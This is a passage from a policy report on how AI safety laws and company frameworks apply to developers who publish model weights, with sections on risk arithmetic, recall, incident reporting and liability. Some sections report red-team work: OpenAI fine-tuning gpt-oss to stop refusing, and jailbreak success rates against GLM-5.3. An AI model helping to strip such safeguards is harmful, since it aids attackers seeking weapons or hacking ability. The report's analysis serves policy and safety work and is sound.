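**Risk analysis.** Before training, a developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, it tries to remove those safeguards itself, gives auditors full access to the weights and compares the model with existing alternatives. It tests again if it changes the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the release plan. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most thorough testing, including an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while a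 model well below the frontier needs much less. After release, the developer relies on indirect evidence instead of usage logs.

**Risk evaluation.** A developer that hosts its model can respond to moderate risk by restricting access, and can tighten those restrictions later. Tse and colleagues consider safety training the only mitigation that still applies after weights are published. They therefore want developers who plan to publish weights to report more uncertainty about the remaining risk than they would for a hosted model, and to consider options short of full publication, such as approving each person who downloads the weights.

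**Risk mitigation.** Here the two frameworks differ most, because Framework 2.0 relies on three measures that end with publication:

- *Customer identity checks.* Download sites and companies that run the model take these over, because the developer no longer stands between the model and its users. Before full release, the developer can still vet the researchers and partners to whom it gives early access.
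- *Limits on what people can send to or receive from an API.* Developers instead filter dangerous material out of the training data and try to build safeguards into the weights that are hard to remove. They can also supply separate filtering models, which help honest users avoid accidents but which anyone can switch off.
- *Oversight of where and how people deploy the model.* The replacements are ways of tracing modified models back to the original, marks that identify AI-made content, and monitoring by download sites and companies that run the model.

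None of these measures fully restores the control the developer gave up. Filtering the training data reduces how much dangerous knowledge a model has, but the model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a document or through a search tool. A determined user can remove identifying marks. Download sites can check who downloads a model, but not who receives the copy next. Restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

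**Risk governance.** The developer keeps its internal committees and reviews, but these have no authority over people outside the company. Tse and colleagues want companies that modify, host or build on a model to have their own procedures, but leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

Their sorting resembles the one used here, since both start from what a developer can no longer do after publishing the weights. They then ask what could replace the lost protection, whereas the test here is whether the developer can still perform a particular duty. The answers can differ. Filtering the training data may make up for the lost API filters in terms of safety, but a company that has promised to screen every request still breaks its promise if it publishes the weights.

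Tse and colleagues also differ on monitoring, which they treat as something that release disrupts because the developer can no longer observe use directly. This report classifies it as a continuing information duty whenever indirect evidence is enough. Their approach is better for deciding how much protection a release would remove, while the one used here is better for deciding whether a developer would be breaking a rule.

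Z.AI has not adopted all of these recommendations as its own commitments. The text is mostly recommendations about what developers "should" do, so it is safer to read it as guidance from a company that publishes strong models than as that company's commitments.

### Other open-weight developers

Mistral has signed the EU Code, so it must write a safety framework for any model classed as having systemic risk. Because the Code requires it to publish at most a summary, outsiders may be unable to check whether Mistral has made commitments that depend on keeping control of model weights.

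The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, though any of them would have to publish a framework if it became a large frontier developer under California or New York law. Tse and colleagues describe guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for disclosing risks, specify prohibited uses and tell people who download a model what their security responsibilities are. Developers can do all of this without keeping control of the weights.

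### The commitments sorted

"Hosted copies only" marks commitments that a company can keep on its own service after publishing the weights. The entries for Z.AI are recommendations that it wrote with Concordia AI.

| Developer | Commitment | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Continuing information |
| Anthropic | Protect weights from theft | Release-time for published weights, though the policy states no end point |
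| Anthropic | Keep robust filters on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Control-dependent for released copies |
| Anthropic | Monitor use; warn, suspend or ban users | Hosted copies only |
| Anthropic | Delay highly capable models in certain situations | Release-time |
| OpenAI | Report on capabilities and safeguards at launch | Release-time |
| OpenAI | Monitor use and act against violations | Hosted copies only |
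| OpenAI | Investigate and report critical safety incidents | Continuing information |
| OpenAI | Mitigate critical safety incidents | Unsettled; depends on whether corrections and warnings are enough |
| Google DeepMind | Assess dangerous capabilities before release | Release-time |
| Google DeepMind | Secure weights at the recommended level | Release-time, with an exception for open releases |
| Google DeepMind | Bring risk to an acceptable level before release | Release-time; may rule out publishing some models |
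| Google DeepMind | Monitor use, moderate accounts and patch jailbreaks | Optional examples; mostly hosted copies only |
| Meta | Test open-weight models after fine-tuning | Release-time |
| Meta | Control access to the weights of high-risk models | Release-time for published weights |
| Meta | Watch for malicious hacking across its products | Hosted copies only |
| Meta | Check that safeguards against chemical and biological risks still work | Continuing information |
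| Meta | Keep safeguards in place throughout a model's lifecycle | Unsettled for released copies |
| Meta | Respond to incidents and update the preparedness report | Continuing information |
| Z.AI | Try to remove a model's safeguards before release | Release-time |
| Z.AI | Filter dangerous material from the training data | Release-time |
| Z.AI | Monitor released models through indirect evidence | Continuing information |
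| Z.AI | Leave identity checks after release to download sites and companies that run the model | Not a duty of the developer |

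## Release-time duties that become harder when control will be lost

Judging whether a model's risks are acceptable counts as a release-time duty because a developer can do it before uploading anything. A serious objection to this classification is that the judgment depends on the control the developer will have after release. Suppose two companies assess equally capable models with equal care. The company that will keep its weights may conclude that release is safe enough because it can rely on filters, account bans and the power to withdraw the model. The other company plans to publish its weights, so it can't rely on any of these and may have to conclude that release is not safe enough.

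The objection is right about the dependence. It applies to a duty if keeping the weights private, with everything else unchanged, could change whether the developer complies. This is true of duties to judge or limit risk, but not of duties to provide a copyright policy, a training-data summary or a notice to the European Commission. The affected duties include the EU Code's Measures 4.2 (proceed only if risks are acceptable) and 5.1 (build safeguards suited to the kind of release), the bans on unreasonably risky releases in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, federal approval before release, and the risk thresholds in companies' own frameworks.

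### How a release decision draws on later control

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to work through roughly five steps, and the plan to publish changes the first four.

1. It estimates what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. For a hosted model, it can assess the finished service, with filters and monitoring in place. For published weights, it should assess the model after fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues recommend.
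2. It considers who those people are. A hosted service can admit some users and refuse others, but published weights reach everyone from casual users to teams with a developer's own resources.
3. It subtracts the harm that its safeguards will prevent. After publication, it can subtract only what is built into the weights and hard to remove.
4. It allows for having been wrong. A hosted developer that underestimated a danger can tighten its filters or switch the model off.
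5. It compares the remaining risk with its limit.

The allowance for error matters because tests often leave a model's risks uncertain. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The model was publicly available, but Anthropic could still respond to new evidence because it held the weights. A developer that published weights despite the same uncertainty could not respond in the same way.

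### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, not estimates of any real model's risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and 1 in 100 of those who get its help succeed only because of it. The developer's limit is one such attack a year. On the developer's own service, filters stop 90 percent of the people who try, and monitoring and account bans stop 80 percent of the rest.

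| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after filters | 100 | 1,000 |
| Left after monitoring and bans | 20 | 1,000 |
| Attacks a year | 0.2 | 10 |
| Within the limit of 1? | Yes | No |

The hosted model could be five times as dangerous, enabling 1 person in 20, and still meet the limit. To publish the weights, the developer would need a model that enabled no more than 1 person in 1,000. The same limit therefore allows a hosted model to be fifty times as helpful to attackers as one whose weights are published.

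Suppose the tests had underestimated the danger tenfold. The hosted model in the table would then cause an expected two attacks a year, or half an attack in total if the developer noticed the error and withdrew the model after three months. An open model that had only just met the limit would cause an expected ten attacks a year, or 30 if people kept using it for three years.

These results depend heavily on how well the hosted safeguards work. If everyone could get past the safeguards, the two columns would be identical. The results also depend on how many people can use the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running that model at 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. If only 100 of the 1,000 people could run the model, publishing would lead to one attack a year and just meet the limit, although companies that host open models would give some of the other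 900 access.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss, which show how much the risk estimate can change when testers modify the model first. The team assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, then trained further versions for biology and for hacking.

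The model that OpenAI planned to ship scored zero on a test of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After modification, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. A developer that had tested only the shipped model would have learned that its refusals worked, but almost nothing about what the model could do once modified.

The other biology results were less alarming. The modified model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a version of o3, OpenAI's closed model, that would not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and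 scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528.

Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The team trained it on 264 security challenges and tested it on harder ones, where any improvement was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

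The tests may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the training sets were fairly small and the tools were basic. They may also overstate the difference between gpt-oss and other open models, because the team did not give those models the same extra training.

OpenAI applied both standards that summer. It released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, while treating it as having reached the High level in biology. It published gpt-oss after concluding that the model stayed below High even when modified. Under the same framework, a hosted product could pass with safeguards that gpt-oss would lose.

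### What filtering the training data achieves

Filtering training data is one of the few safeguards a developer can still rely on after publishing a model's weights, because users cannot switch off the model's lack of knowledge. If filtering works well, it reduces the difference in risk between publishing the weights and keeping control of them.

OpenAI had disappointing results when it roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut, and found that the two performed about equally in biology with refusals removed from both. The team saw one possible benefit, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology data.

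More thorough filtering seems to work better. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. It took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues cite this study among several in which filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, without losing ability at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the paper by Casper and colleagues, so that paper's favourable account is not independent.

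Casper and colleagues think the mixed results may come from differences in how developers filter and what they target. Filtering out a whole field of science appears to protect more durably than filtering out a niche topic or trying to change a behavior, such as how readily the model refuses. Removing half of a dataset also leaves the other half for the model to learn from, which may help explain OpenAI's result. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

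### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by filtering its training data. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

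It then ran an in-house test using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

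The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model was still far more capable than the one it replaced. The comparison is useful because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard. It does not show whether the safeguard would withstand fine-tuning to recover the lost ability, since neither Maier nor Constantin mentions such a test. An open-weight developer applying the stricter standard would also need that result.

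### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Besides using safeguards, Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but published the weights on 28 August, after its security partners had evaluated the model. Cornelißen reports that Z.AI held the weights back because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Z.AI reported a score of 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in a statement quoted by traeai.

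*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights. The article lists three protections that Z.AI added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI could rely on all three during the two weeks of controlled access. After the weights were published, only the training was sure to come with every copy, and users could alter it.

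That training was weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so the comparison deserves some caution. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

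*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had also limited its release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI's partners had two weeks with its model before the restrictions ended.

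A staged release is still a useful release-time measure because it can reveal a problem while the developer can still act, and it gives defenders a head start. But the last stage is full publication, and the earlier restrictions do not reduce the risk after that. If the partners had found GLM-5.3 safe enough only with screening and monitoring, Z.AI would have had to retrain the model, wait longer or keep it hosted.

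### Whether the stricter answer is justified

Supporters of these rules can reply that they apply the same standard to both developers, but to different facts. In the invented calculation, publishing leads to ten attacks a year and hosting leads to 0.2. A regulator that ignored this difference would be favouring open release.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. If that continues, decisions about hosted and open release will diverge further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose several levels of openness, with developers moving to a more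 open level only after there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

I would keep these judgments in the release-time group, but note that they depend on what the developer can still control after release. A duty to be able to shut down every copy rules out publishing even a harmless model, while a duty to judge risk rules out publishing only a model that is too dangerous without the lost controls. The developer can always comply with the second duty by keeping the weights private, but that may not help a company whose business is publishing the strongest possible models.

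### The argument from added risk

Open-weight developers can argue that a release should count only for the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. In the invented calculation, if an existing downloadable model already enabled 9.5 of the ten attacks, publishing the new model would add half an attack a year, which is within the limit.

OpenAI gave this argument more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Moonshot reasoned similarly. Maier reports that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability and considered Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

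A more relevant comparison in Moonshot's test is with DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. The cuts lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points, from above that mark to below it. By Moonshot's figures, releasing Kimi without the cuts would have given attackers a stronger downloadable model than they already had, at least for this kind of task.

The choice of comparison can decide how much risk a new open model appears to add. The added risk looks small if testers compare it with a closed model whose safeguards they have switched off, as US government testers did when they assessed Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the public versions of those closed models keep their safeguards on. In the invented calculation, a hosted model of equal ability with its safeguards on leads to only 0.2 attacks a year, so publishing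 the weights adds 9.8. If the hosted model were counted without its safeguards, the added risk would be zero.

There is some reason to count part of that ability, because attackers do get past the safeguards on hosted models. Wallace and colleagues used the unrestricted version of o3 as an upper estimate of what attackers could obtain by doing so. Still, the fairest comparison for published weights is probably other published weights, plus whatever attackers can actually get from closed services.

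Added risk can also accumulate. If ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.9 attacks a year, each stays within the limit of one, but together they add nine. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release openly. The less careful company's release then gives everyone else a reason to publish.

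A developer whose open model is the first to reach a dangerous ability is also the least able to use this argument. GLM-5.3 was stronger on Irregular's tests than any earlier openly available model, so Z.AI could not have justified publishing it by pointing to an equally capable model that people could already download. The hypothetical developer would face the same problem on 1 March 2027 if its model led all open models in a dangerous ability. It could launch the hosted version that day and keep the weights private until it had a version that was safe enough after modification.

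## Testing the claims of burden on open-weight developers

Many critics say AI safety rules demand things that open-weight developers cannot do. This section tests nine such claims against the rules they target in California, New York, the EU and Congress. Five are wrong and four are partly right. The opposite complaint, that EU measures leave risk unaddressed once weights are public, is correct.

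### How to check a claim

Checking a claim takes five steps.

1. Find the provision. Nobody can test a complaint about "regulation" until someone points to the clause that creates the duty.
2. Read the text in force or, for a bill, the latest version.
3. Check whether the rule covers the developers the speaker has in mind.
4. Place the duty in its group: release-time, continuing information or control-dependent.
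5. Ask whether a closed developer bears the same cost.

A claim holds if the text requires what the speaker says it requires. It holds in part if the text requires this only for some models or copies, or only under one disputed reading, or if the duty is harder than usual to meet but still possible. Otherwise it fails.

Some well-known complaints fail at the first step because they don't concern a specific legal clause. In summer 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models. According to Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, the letter asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. The signatories were responding to talk of a ban, which would stop open release, but there was no clause to classify. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of opposing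 a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. His complaint isn't counted either, because it was about a company's policy position.

The second step matters because these texts change quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with New York's RAISE Act as it stood in 2025. That version had penalties of up to $30 million, covered developers that spent $100 million on computing, and banned unreasonably risky deployments. The March 2026 rewrite removed or replaced all three provisions, so a critic who relied on the comparison today would be criticizing provisions that are no longer in the law.

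### Shutdown and monitoring

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Fortune in August 2024 that the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047 would devastate the open-source community. She expected programmers to hesitate before building on software that someone else might switch off. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bill's critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

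The version the legislature passed at the end of that month limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, so people running downloaded copies would have had no reason to fear losing them. A closed developer would have had the same duty over its own copies. The claim therefore fails, although the bill as introduced could be read the way the critics read it. SB 53 has no shutdown duty.

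The objection could succeed against the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress, if that bill's shutdown duty covers released copies.

The monitoring claim comes from *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, by the security researcher De Gregorio (May 2025). He argued that rules requiring monitoring or control disproportionately burden open-weight developers, who cannot see how others use their models, and concluded that such rules were "implicitly favouring closed models". He was discussing the third draft of the EU Code of Practice and liability proposals such as SB 1047.

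The final Code does not require developers to monitor all downstream use, and they can use most of the methods it lists without hosting the model. It requires them to monitor finished AI systems only if they provide or deploy those systems themselves. A closed developer usually has such systems, so it has more to monitor than a company that publishes weights and hosts nothing. The claim of a burden on open-weight developers therefore fails, except for a company that has promised in its own safety framework to monitor every copy.

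Slater argues that obligations should match a developer's actual knowledge and control. The final Code largely follows that principle on monitoring.

### Recall and incident reports

The point about recall is partly factual. Khawam wrote in September 2026 that developers lose control once they publish model weights. Khawam was not criticizing a particular recall rule, but the EU has two against which the point can be tested.

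Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Whether an open-weight developer can comply with a recall request depends on whether the AI Act requires it to complete the recall or only to attempt it. No court has decided this.

The other rule is Measure 4.2 of the Code. It binds only signatories, but the stricter reading is more persuasive here. The claim therefore holds in part, but it does not apply to models that stay within acceptable risk, as most probably do.

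Closed developers also have their clearest advantage here, because they can withdraw a model in about a day, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. The Commission has so far responded that it would use its powers "in extreme cases", which offers some reassurance to most open-weight developers, though not to a developer whose model is such a case.

The complaint about incident reporting is that developers cannot report incidents they cannot detect. In January 2026 the law firm Burgher Gray argued that diagnosing an incident within New York's 72-hour window was a basic problem for developers generally. De Gregorio explains that open weights make this harder because attackers can run the model on their own computers, leaving the developer no record, and can disable watermarks that might identify it. Investigators may then know that someone used AI in an attack but not which model.

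The reporting periods start only when a developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer that never learns of an attack has not missed a deadline. When it learns of one, it can report what it knows and add to the report later.

So open-weight developers can report incidents, but it can be harder for them. A company with logs may confirm within hours that its model was involved, whereas an open-weight developer may spend all of New York's 72 hours trying to get a copy of the altered model. But logs also reveal incidents that a closed developer must then report and an open-weight developer would never have found. The claim of burden holds in part, and is strongest against New York's deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum counts a 72-hour deadline among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. California dropped it in favour of 15 days, but New York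 adopted it.

### Security rules and small developers

A rule that requires developers to protect their weights from unauthorised release might seem to forbid them from giving the weights away. This is a possible objection, but it has no named source.

This claim fails because it confuses theft with publication. In both the EU Code and the two state laws, the duty to protect weights ends once the developer publishes them. The burden is heavier for closed developers, which have to protect their weights for as long as they keep them. De Gregorio also read the draft Code's security commitment as covering unreleased weights, and complained that it did nothing after release.

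Critics of SB 1047 also claimed that it would impose heavy paperwork on small developers. At a hearing whose transcript CalMatters published, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. He called online claims that it would cover tiny startups "scare tactics." *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, which collects objections to an early version, traces one wave of them to a disputed claim that legislators had fast-tracked the bill. In fact, they had referred it to two policy committees, one of which produced a 38-page analysis.

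The claim that SB 1047 would have burdened small developers fails, because Wiener was right that the bill didn't cover them. It would also fail against the laws that followed, which apply only above 10^26 training operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a run of that size would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. Most of the paperwork these laws require also applies only to developers with revenue above a high threshold.

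The EU is less lenient toward a small company with a very large model, because its systemic-risk category has no revenue test. A startup in that category would have the full duties whether or not it published the weights, so the complaint is more about size than openness.

A similar complaint succeeded against another California law. The Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Slater explains that this works for Windows or an iPhone but not for many versions of Linux, which rely on volunteer maintainers and may have no central accounts. Open-source organisations and developers warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state. Legislators then excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute,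 and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The age law is not in the count because it is not an AI safety rule, but the complaint about it is an example of a sound one. The critics identified a clause that covered them, and they lacked the accounts needed to comply. Legislators would find it hard to copy that solution for frontier AI, because exempting every model with a permissive licence would free the strongest open-weight models from testing as well as from duties their developers cannot perform. The EU refused that exemption for models with systemic risk.

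### Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, in a statement by its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, that it would not sign the Code. Because Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, its refusal might look like evidence that open-weight developers cannot follow the Code. Kroet (2025) notes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta had already accused the Commission of stifling innovation through its work on these models.

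Kaplan gave two reasons in a statement reproduced in Khayat's *AI Act* (2026): the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers", and some of its measures go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause. He expected overreach to slow the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and to hurt European companies that build on those models.

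Kaplan's statement does not concern control of weights. It did not mention open release, monitoring, recall or copies that Meta could no longer reach, and a closed developer could have made the same statement.

MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of specific chapters. If Meta had objected only to the safety chapter, where control of weights matters, it could have signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI did sign a single chapter, though it was the one on safety. Meta may have had private concerns about recall, but its public reasons are broader.

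Those reasons are partly valid. The Code is unclear about what signatories must do when a published model becomes dangerous. Measure 4.2 also arguably goes beyond the Act, because it can oblige a signatory to recall a model without a request from the Commission. But much of the uncertainty comes from Article 55 of the Act, which applies to Meta even though it did not sign the Code. According to Khayat, the Commission had also announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign.

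### The open-source exemption

De Gregorio also criticizes the Act's exemption for "free and open-source" models, because he thinks the phrase is ambiguous and both readings are bad. If it requires developers to release their training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption and face the full duties for systemic risk, which might discourage their release. If publishing the weights is enough, dangerous models might escape scrutiny.

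The Commission's later guidelines resolved most of this. A developer can qualify without releasing its training data, and it cannot use the exemption to shield a dangerous model from scrutiny, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Failing to qualify adds only the ordinary documentation duties that closed developers already have, since the systemic-risk duties depend on a model's capabilities. The claim does not hold under the current guidance, though the definition was less clear when De Gregorio wrote.

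### Release approval and liability in the SAFE AI Act

A more serious objection is that the SAFE AI Act, whose discussion draft came out on 2 December 2026, would end open weights by combining release approval with liability for modified versions. This objection has no named speaker either.

The objection to approval requirements is overstated. A developer can have its model tested while it still has the only copy of the weights, and closed developers would need to pass the same tests. But a model that would pass as a hosted service might fail if its weights were to be released for download. If that happened to every leading model, developers could release only weaker ones openly.

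A separate constitutional objection may help open-weight developers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A company that wants to publish weights could use that argument to challenge the refusal of a license. The argument applies less easily to a company that only wants to sell access to a hosted model.

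Liability could be the larger burden. If the liability that Hashim and colleagues describe covered versions modified by strangers, an open-weight developer could face claims for years over copies it cannot find or correct. A closed developer would be responsible for far fewer modified versions, mainly those that customers make through its service. If the rule covered only the model as released, the difference in burden between open and closed developers would be much smaller.

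De Gregorio argues that some liability proposals implicitly require developers to prevent modification, which is infeasible for public weights. A duty to pay compensation does not itself require prevention, but it could have the same effect if the amounts were large enough, because developers could reliably avoid paying only by keeping the weights private. Slater cites an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. That is a reason to make whoever deploys a modified version share the liability.

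The bill's sponsors argue for it in more general terms. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that no industry "gets to police itself". Her co-sponsor Celeste Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. Neither mentioned open weights. Don Beyer, the third sponsor, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so open-weight developers could ask which versions the liability would cover.

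One possible compromise is a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they had followed specified practices. De Gregorio would offer one to developers that evaluate their models carefully, publish the results and follow a responsible release process. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one specifically for open weights, partly because Chinese models have become the default choice for people who want to download and modify a model. A safe harbour would deal with the fear of endless lawsuits, but it would not help a developer whose model the government had refused to approve.

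The objection is partly right. An approval requirement alone would not end open-weight releases, but strict approval rules combined with broad liability might end them for the most capable models.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics think the rules ask too little of open-weight developers. De Gregorio argues this in the same paper where he complains about burden. He writes that rate limits, access controls and monitoring stop working when people can run a model themselves, and that the draft Code's measures on securing unreleased weights and monitoring after release "do not address the risks once weights are released".

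The final Code did not close this gap. Monitoring may show that people are misusing a model, but a corrected version helps only those who install it. The Commission's powers under Article 93 do not cover download sites or most people who remove a model's safeguards.

One defense of the EU rules is that they put the protection before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. That defense is good if the developer judges correctly, but the EU has few ways to correct a mistake. The complaint therefore holds for the period after release, although the EU does not ignore the risks of open weights altogether.

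De Gregorio calls monitoring duties both too heavy and ineffective. A duty can be both, but under the final Code, easing the burden also made monitoring less effective. Developers could not have met a requirement to observe every released copy. The drafters accepted indirect evidence instead, which made the duty manageable but is also part of the reason much of the misuse after release goes unobserved.

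Regulators would probably have to place duties on someone else to close this gap. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. De Gregorio prefers to act earlier by restricting specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. Under his approach, a developer might publish the main weights but keep the components most useful for hacking behind identity checks, though he admits this would be technically difficult.

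### The count

The last column compares a closed developer's cost with that of an open-weight developer.

| Claim | Speaker and date | Target | Result | Closed developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is impossible | Li, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Fails | Similar; each shuts down the copies it controls |
| Developers must monitor all downstream use | De Gregorio, May 2025 | Draft EU Code | Fails | Usually higher, because it runs its own service |
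| Recall is impossible | Khawam, September 2026, as a general point | EU recall rules | Holds in part | Much lower |
| Developers cannot report incidents they cannot see | Burgher Gray, January 2026, on the deadline | RAISE Act | Holds in part | Mixed; logs help diagnosis but reveal more incidents |
| Security rules forbid publication | No named speaker | EU Code and state laws | Fails | Higher, because protection has to continue |
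| Paperwork crushes small developers | Online critics, 2024 | SB 1047 | Fails | Same |
| The Code is uncertain and exceeds the Act | Kaplan for Meta, July 2025 | EU Code | Holds in part | Mostly the same; lower for recall |
| The open-source exemption is unworkable | De Gregorio, May 2025 | EU AI Act | Fails | Higher, because it cannot use the exemption |
| Approval and liability would end open weights | No named speaker | SAFE AI Act draft | Holds in part | Same tests; probably lower liability |

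Four of the nine claims hold in part and five fail. Excluding the two with no named speaker, three hold in part and four fail. The complaint about the gap after release is separate because it alleges that the burden is too small.

These numbers depend heavily on which claims the table includes. Li's objection would have held in part if it had been to the AI Kill Switch Act. Counting the age law would add a claim that held in full against the law's original text. A claim that nobody could publish a model's weights and still keep Anthropic's commitment to filter requests on every copy would also hold in full. Two of the five claims that failed came from one author, who was writing about a draft that the EU later changed.

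The count also weights every claim equally, though a developer might reasonably care more about a recall order it could never obey than about all five failed claims together. The table is more useful for finding the provisions worth arguing about than for judging which side is right.

### Whether the rules favour closed incumbents

As written, the rules in force mostly do not favour established closed companies, despite claims that they do. Most duties burden open-weight and closed developers about equally, and some, such as security duties, burden closed developers more.

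The claim of burden is more convincing for the most dangerous models, because an open-weight developer may have to keep its weights private when a closed rival can launch. That gives the rival a commercial advantage, even if the difference in risk justifies it. The disadvantage affects companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which publish some of the strongest models, far more than small teams that fine-tune those models.

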